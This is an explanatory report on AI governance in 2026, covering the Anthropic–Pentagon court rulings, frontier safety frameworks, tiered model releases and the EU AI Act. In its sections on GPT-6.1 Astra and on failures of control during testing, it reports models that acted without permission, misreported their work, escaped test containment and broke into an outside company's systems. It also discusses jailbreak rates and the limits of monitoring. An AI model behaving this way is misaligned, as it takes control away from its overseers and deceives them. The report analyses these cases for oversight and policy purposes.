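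The approver still needs the 1% limit to tell the two uses apart, and the drone must now also stay on the battlefield. Uber's experience with mapped routes suggests that a limit built into the drone's navigation would be stronger than an instruction to its operators. Vehicles also move, so an area that was mostly military in the morning might be full of fleeing families by the afternoon.

Cummings's ban would be much easier to enforce, because officials would not need to test every product or argue about where a battlefield ends. But it would also exclude a generative model that had proved better than the guidance system it would replace. If the reason for the ban is unreliability, the ban should end once a model is reliable enough, so someone would eventually have to define how reliable a model must be.

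Accreditation by use has a different weakness, which is that approved uses can also be dangerous. According to Fox News, the American military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. If a model summarising intelligence wrongly labels a school as a barracks, and an officer relies on the summary to order an attack, a human has still made the final decision, so neither Anthropic's limit nor OpenAI's would prevent the attack. An approver would need to measure how often officers catch such errors, just as a hospital should measure how often doctors do.

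### The two court rulings

On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced later that afternoon that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

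On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI and had denied it due process. One of the two laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found the designation arbitrary, noting that Michael had written to Amodei the day after its official date to say that the two sides were "very close". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

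On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

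According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

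The judges gave different accounts of how Anthropic enforced its limits. Lin described the limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual, with no technical enforcement. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. The difference matters because Anthropic cannot add a trained refusal to a model it has already delivered, but it can add one to the next version, and the Pentagon would have to find it by testing. Lin noted that the government's records did not explain why its own tests would be insufficient to find hidden biases. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that no test covers every situation in a war, but this is also true of every other supplier's model.

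The appeals court's reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI's safety software too, since classifiers also stop a model from doing what a user asks. OpenAI may be at less risk in practice because it accepted "all lawful purposes". Henderson warned that contractors now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lin recorded what Anthropic believed about this. The government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit considered reliability only in terms of whether Claude would follow the military's instructions, and a model that does so may still be unable to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

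### The rehearing request and the defence bill

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

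Two days later, the court had still not announced a decision. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a victory for Anthropic would still not establish how reliable a model in a weapon has to be.

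Congress could address that question more directly. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need a way for humans to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These are some of the guardrails Amodei could have meant. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, one of the uses Stix and colleagues would exclude whatever the safeguards.

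Some of these controls would work only while the drone is connected to its operator. An operator cannot stop a drone that no longer receives her signal, which is when it is most likely to be acting alone. A time limit or boundary stored on the drone would still work.

The draft has no numerical standard either. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", but the Pentagon has proposed, in the same year, to cut that office's budget by two thirds. More usefully, the department would have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it also recorded how often the weapons were used, officials could eventually calculate error rates in real conditions and set a limit based on them.

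The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so these provisions could change or be dropped. The committee had largely followed a proposal by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Reed to be in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. As chair, he would be well placed to propose the rules again if the negotiators drop them this year.

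## Frontier models released with different safeguards to different users

Developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, have to set terms for all their customers, including some who want the same ability for opposite purposes, such as finding security flaws to fix them or to exploit them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the public a restricted version of their strongest models and gave selected organisations wider access.

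### How a company's safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a developer's policy for handling dangerous abilities. It starts by defining an ability that could cause severe harm and the level at which it becomes a concern. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

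The developer then tests the model to find the limit of its capabilities, so the testers try to bring out everything it can do. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that companies typically test during training, before deployment and after deployment. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if those safeguards are not good enough.

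A model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold can still be released. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that was far enough below the threshold. The company could also deploy a model above the threshold once the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed no additional ones. In the second case, safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

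Such a policy doesn't set an acceptable level of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasted capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by no more than a set number of percentage points. British nuclear regulators have a similar limit and consider it unacceptable for a member of the public to face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation. In 2024 no frontier AI company seemed to have an equivalent.

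Risk estimates are unreliable, and they are also open to bias because a company that has to stay below a risk limit has a reason to underestimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk they would accept, use that to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

Suppose a company will accept one serious cyberattack in 100 years as a result of its model, and expects 200 people a year to try to use the model for one. If the model enabled 5% of these attempts to succeed, it would cause ten attacks a year without safeguards, so the safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 1,000 of these attacks. A weaker model that enabled only 1 in 20,000 attempts to succeed would meet the target without safeguards, so the company should set its capability threshold at about that level. In practice, the company would be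 guessing both the number of attackers and their success rate, so Koessler and colleagues would let such a calculation inform a threshold but not determine it.

### The rules at three companies

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them in time, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). It still has capability thresholds, including one for speeding up AI research and one for producing novel chemical or biological weapons.

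OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, but says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The same comparison found that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of the board. In each case, the company itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies may have changed the details since 2025.

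### One Anthropic model with two sets of permissions

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has the full set of safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is only for organisations that Anthropic selects. The company kept this division on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for "hand-picked organizations" (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a 2026 blog post).

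Anthropic had described the idea in 2024. Its plan for more dangerous models had four layers: restricted access, software that screens requests and answers in real time, slower checks of past conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered *jailbreaks*, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. If a trustworthy partner needed looser screening for useful work, Anthropic would vet them first. It called this a "compensating control", because it would make up for the looser screening.

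How good the vetting has to be depends on how well the filter it replaces works. Suppose 100 users of the public version want to do serious harm and the filters miss 1% of their attempts, so one gets help. If the selected organisations have no filter, every malicious person among their staff gets help. To keep the expected harm no higher than from the public version, Anthropic could let in at most one such person. A thief who stole an employee's password would also get past the vetting, so Anthropic has to check its partners' security as well as their intentions.

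The two versions therefore need different evidence. For Fable, the main question is how well the filters work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the company's filters against biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who tried to defeat the filters for rewards between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had met its goal of at least matching their combined findings.

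Automated attacks that take few resources to run make the filters easier to test. Finding more jailbreaks than outsiders do shows that Anthropic searches well, but it doesn't show that the filters miss few attacks. To show that, Anthropic would also need to measure how often the repaired filters fail against new attempts.

In its system card for the two models, which describes their tests and risks, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged it to be below the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Given this assessment, a company can reasonably give such a model to a vetted laboratory but has good reason not to give it to everyone.

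Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers another danger from Mythos 5, that the model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The report's central claims express probability in words. For example, it rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic, and as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that is right, restricting Mythos to selected customers does little to reduce the larger part of this risk, because Anthropic's own staff also use the model. "Somewhat likely" is also too vague to compare with the kind of numerical limit Koessler and colleagues wanted.

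### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it began releasing the model on 3 September.

Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and produced working attacks. One such success is strong evidence that a model has a capability, whereas thousands of failures may only mean that the testers gave it too little help. It is therefore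 much easier for a company to establish that a model is above a ceiling than below one.

OpenAI divided access by user and type of work. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that it also rates Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

| User | Permission |
|---|---|
| General public | Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests |
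| Accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk | Astra, which refuses a wider range of cyber requests |
| A small group of testers, then members of the Daybreak Blue programme | Astra for advanced defensive security work |
| Selected customers in the Daybreak Red programme | GPT-6 Cyber for authorised work such as testing a client's defences |

The argument for the last two permissions is that defenders need the same ability as attackers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. If OpenAI had withheld the model from everyone, attackers might have found some of those flaws first.

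#### What the tests of the safeguards show

OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get around its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded.

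Real attempts are not independent, and a refusal is only the first safeguard. OpenAI also uses classifiers, as in its Pentagon contract, and looks for abuse afterward. To judge the release, an approver would need to know how often determined attackers get past all the safeguards together, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would do harm without a malicious user. It gave the model very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Astra never tried to attack them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of these tests. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to act as people intend.

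The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during these tests, so the results describe the model rather than the product the public uses, as do those of OpenAI's own test. Astra behaved perfectly in one set of situations but evidently not in another. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that a company whose model has only done better on its tests should claim no more than that.

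A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the reasoning that Astra writes as it works. OpenAI (2026) later revised Astra's system card to clarify that the measure covers only written reasoning, so it would miss a model that noticed the test without writing about it.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The interruptions don't directly endanger anyone, but they give the company a commercial reason to loosen the controls later.

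### GPT-6.1 Astra and the failure to stay within scope

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

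In another improvement, the model was less likely to give up before finishing a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain described a trade-off between a model that pushes through obstacles and one that stops where it should. An agent that works around restrictions it should respect may finish more of its work, but its users can't safely leave it unsupervised.

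This was a suitability threshold, because the concern was how the model behaved in ordinary work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it exceeded a capability threshold, because it trusted the safeguards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra for falling below a minimum standard for behavior, although by then OpenAI had the same kind of monitoring available. At the start of the month, OpenAI had written that such monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

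The false reports help explain why more controls might not have been enough. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action. A user who relies on the model's own account of its work will probably approve a harmful action if that account is wrong, which would be a common-cause failure. A monitor that reads the model's actions directly avoids this problem, but it will have to keep interrupting the model if the model often exceeds its permission.

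The decision leaves open whether some set of controls could have worked. OpenAI did not publish the score it required, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to gain from releasing a successor that behaved worse. The standard also applied specifically to release. Jain said the bar is especially high for models released to users, and OpenAI continued to study and refine the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

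An earlier case shows how a narrower use can be acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI restored limited access only after it had improved the model's behaviour, begun monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps, and let users see and control more of what the model did. The added controls helped, but OpenAI had also changed the model and kept the number of users small.

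### Failures of control during testing

A model withheld from the public can still cause harm while its developer trains and tests it. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and entered outside organisations' systems, so far without serious consequences.

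In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. If so, it already had an adequate control but was not using it in the test, partly because testers have to remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do. They then depend almost entirely on the test environment to contain the model.

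In September, another OpenAI model, still in training, got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

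In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every request is blocked if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. The system shortens the delay between deciding to stop a job and stopping it, so it would have made little difference in September if staff had spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

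As with the Autopilot crash figures, we can't calculate a miss rate from these incidents, but they show that a developer can't treat containment as certain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, showed a loss of control.

### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to score better on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation should ideally become a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible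 argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. According to Raj, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI calls a full safety case a "north star" and admits that developers will struggle to match the rigour of the aviation or nuclear industries, because each increase in ability brings new behaviour.

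The proposal moves the decision earlier, which makes sense because the summer's incidents happened before release. A safety case for training also has to specify what the model will do, what it can reach and who can stop it. A developer might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. Its evidence could concern the computer network rather than the model, just as the furnace owner has to prove that the trip works, but not that the neural network does. The evidence would have to rule out every gap, because a single one like the gap the model found in September would disprove the claim.

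A safety case can include both a suitability threshold and operational controls, but it doesn't determine how strong either has to be. A long, orderly argument can still rest on one untested assumption. Each case therefore needs a reviewer who knows enough to find such an assumption and has the authority to reject the case.

### Companies that set and grade their own thresholds

The most common objection to company frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the safeguards and profits from the release. This objection matters more as new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. Partly because of those laws, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

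A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published its rewritten policy. According to Semafor, the company dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

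Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at an awkward time, on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5 and judged the model to be below that threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the danger more closely, and the new definition may well be better. An outsider would have to apply the old wording to Mythos 5 to find out whether the change affected the result, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence needed to do that.

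Anthropic has been fairly open about such changes. It publishes each version of the policy and a record of what it altered. In 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, an error that could make a dangerous model look safe. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. But Anthropic judged these breaches itself, decided that they posed little risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

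#### What the companies reply

Anthropic describes its policy as a "living document" that should improve as the company learns. In April 2026 it clarified that it may pause development when the policy doesn't require it. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

In November Anthropic's chief executive offered some evidence that the company would use this freedom. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful companies start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy their safety practices. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones,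 according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where leading companies are often only months apart. It shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it. But a customer or regulator can't plan around a voluntary delay as they could around a fixed commitment, because the company may decide differently next time.

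In November, OpenAI responded to the complaint about self-grading by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. ITPro reports that, depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and unreleased models, and talk to the researchers responsible.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of access similar to an employee's. Critics, including thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, say the new terms fall short of that. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently,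 though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These terms should still make it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result, but the company continues to decide what to release.

Both companies now want rules that also bind their competitors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block a model's training, internal use or release. Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on capability. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits.

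OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

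Amodei's proposal answers the objection better because it would put the final decision outside the company. Koessler and colleagues also argued that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator with the power to block a release would still need to set a limit on acceptable risk, or it would have to judge each model by whatever standard its developer proposed.

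## General laws: prohibitions, performance duties and required controls

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets regulators order an AI system off the market. It covers AI in most settings, including toys, courts and hospitals. The nearest American equivalent is a memorandum on how federal agencies may use AI. Each has to cover hundreds of different tasks, and neither sets a maximum error rate for any of them. Both use words such as "appropriate" instead, so a lot depends on who interprets them.

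### How the AI Act sorts uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images among them. Better accuracy or supervision would not make these practices legal. But some bans have exceptions that depend on how people use the system. For example, the Act bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, but allows software to support an investigator who already has objective facts linking that person to a crime. Green's "red lines" would prohibit all predictive policing.

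Article 6 classes other uses as high-risk according to their purpose. The first group is safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The second is the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, border control and access to public benefits. The classification does not depend on how well a system performs, so even an excellent recruitment tool is high-risk.

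A developer can argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The developer makes the initial judgement itself and must document it. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

High-risk systems have to meet several duties at once, three of which matter most here:

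- Article 9 requires the developer to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". It also has to test the system before release, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
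- Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The developer has to declare the accuracy in the instructions.

Article 9 ranks the ways to reduce risk in much the same order as functional safety engineers do.

### The dates after July 2026

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties.

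| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
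| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

### One system through the articles

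Suppose a city can give housing assistance to 1,000 households and receives 10,000 applications. A company offers software that ranks the applicants by need, using income, family size, disability and the condition of their current home.

Article 5 does not ban this software. It might if the software marked people down for their social media posts, because social scoring includes treating people badly for behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. It remains high-risk even if a caseworker makes the final decision, because ranking people by their personal circumstances is profiling.

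The company next tests the software on old applications that experts have already judged. Of the 1,000 neediest households, the software puts 700 in its top 1,000. A lottery would have found about 100, so the software is useful, but 300 needy households would get nothing. The software passes if the company chose a threshold of 65%, but if it chose 80%, the software fails and the company has to improve it before selling it. Article 9 requires a threshold appropriate to the purpose, which rules out 10%, but a company could probably defend either 65% or 80%.

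The software may also work less well for some applicants than the average indicates. For example, it could find 670 of 900 needy households whose applicants are native speakers, but only 30 of 100 whose applicants are not. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, so the company would have to address this gap even if the overall rate of 70% were acceptable. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which makes the gap easier to find.

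Human oversight could help some of the 300. Suppose the city has caseworkers read the top 1,500 applications, which include 850 of the 1,000 neediest households. Even if the caseworkers made no mistakes, they would miss the other 150 because they would never see those applications. The city has to choose people with the competence, training and authority for this work, unlike Idaho's reviewers of disability assistance.

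Low accuracy alone could therefore block the software, either because it falls below the company's own threshold or because it is not "appropriate" under Article 15. Good oversight under Article 14 does not excuse a developer from Article 15, which is consistent with the threshold side's position. But what is appropriate depends on the purpose. An accuracy of 70% might be too low for awarding assistance automatically but acceptable for deciding which applications caseworkers read first, if they eventually read them all. The company can therefore defend the same accuracy more easily if it narrows the software's permitted uses.

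For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including decisions about public benefits, the developer assesses its own compliance and can sell the software without outside approval. The city must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but no regulator has to approve the 70% figure. The makers of IDx-DR, by contrast, needed FDA authorization before they could sell it.

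High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must eventually comply, but the Act originally gave them until August 2030. A city that installs the software in 2026 may therefore have more than three years before these duties apply to it.

### Who decides what is appropriate

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges. In practice the developer judges first, a national authority can disagree later, and a court can overrule the authority. Technical standards are meant to make these judgements more predictable. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, says their role is to define how developers can meet the Act's requirements.

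The most important standards are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked for standards in areas including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*.

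By early December 2026, it had cited only one, EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that following the standard gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work. The standard gives no such presumption for accuracy, human oversight or residual risk.

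Other standards are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent out drafts on risk management and logging for comment in May 2026, along with a cybersecurity draft planned for publication in January 2027. Even a finished accuracy standard will probably specify how to choose and report a measure rather than set a minimum score, because no single score could suit exam marking, border control and housing assistance.

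To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that drafts with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would address any comments in the next version. Companies could therefore rely for some time on a standard with a weakness that someone had already pointed out.

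The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The secrecy is a serious concern because deciding how many needy households a city may overlook is a political choice as well as a technical one, and those households are unlikely to have a representative on a standards committee.

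### The capability test for general-purpose models

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This dangerous-capability threshold rises whenever the best models improve.

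Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) times the *tokens* (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

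The main advantage of counting training calculations is that a developer can estimate the number before training begins. But better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer calculations, so the Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the limit may argue that the model poses no such risk.

A developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Meeting these duties doesn't show that the model is accurate enough to rank housing applicants, so a company that builds ranking software on it must still comply with Articles 9, 14 and 15.

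### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers federal agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems.

M-25-21 has no list of banned uses. It focuses on *high-impact AI*, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is used this way in any of 15 categories, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits.

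For each high-impact use, an agency must test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback. The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

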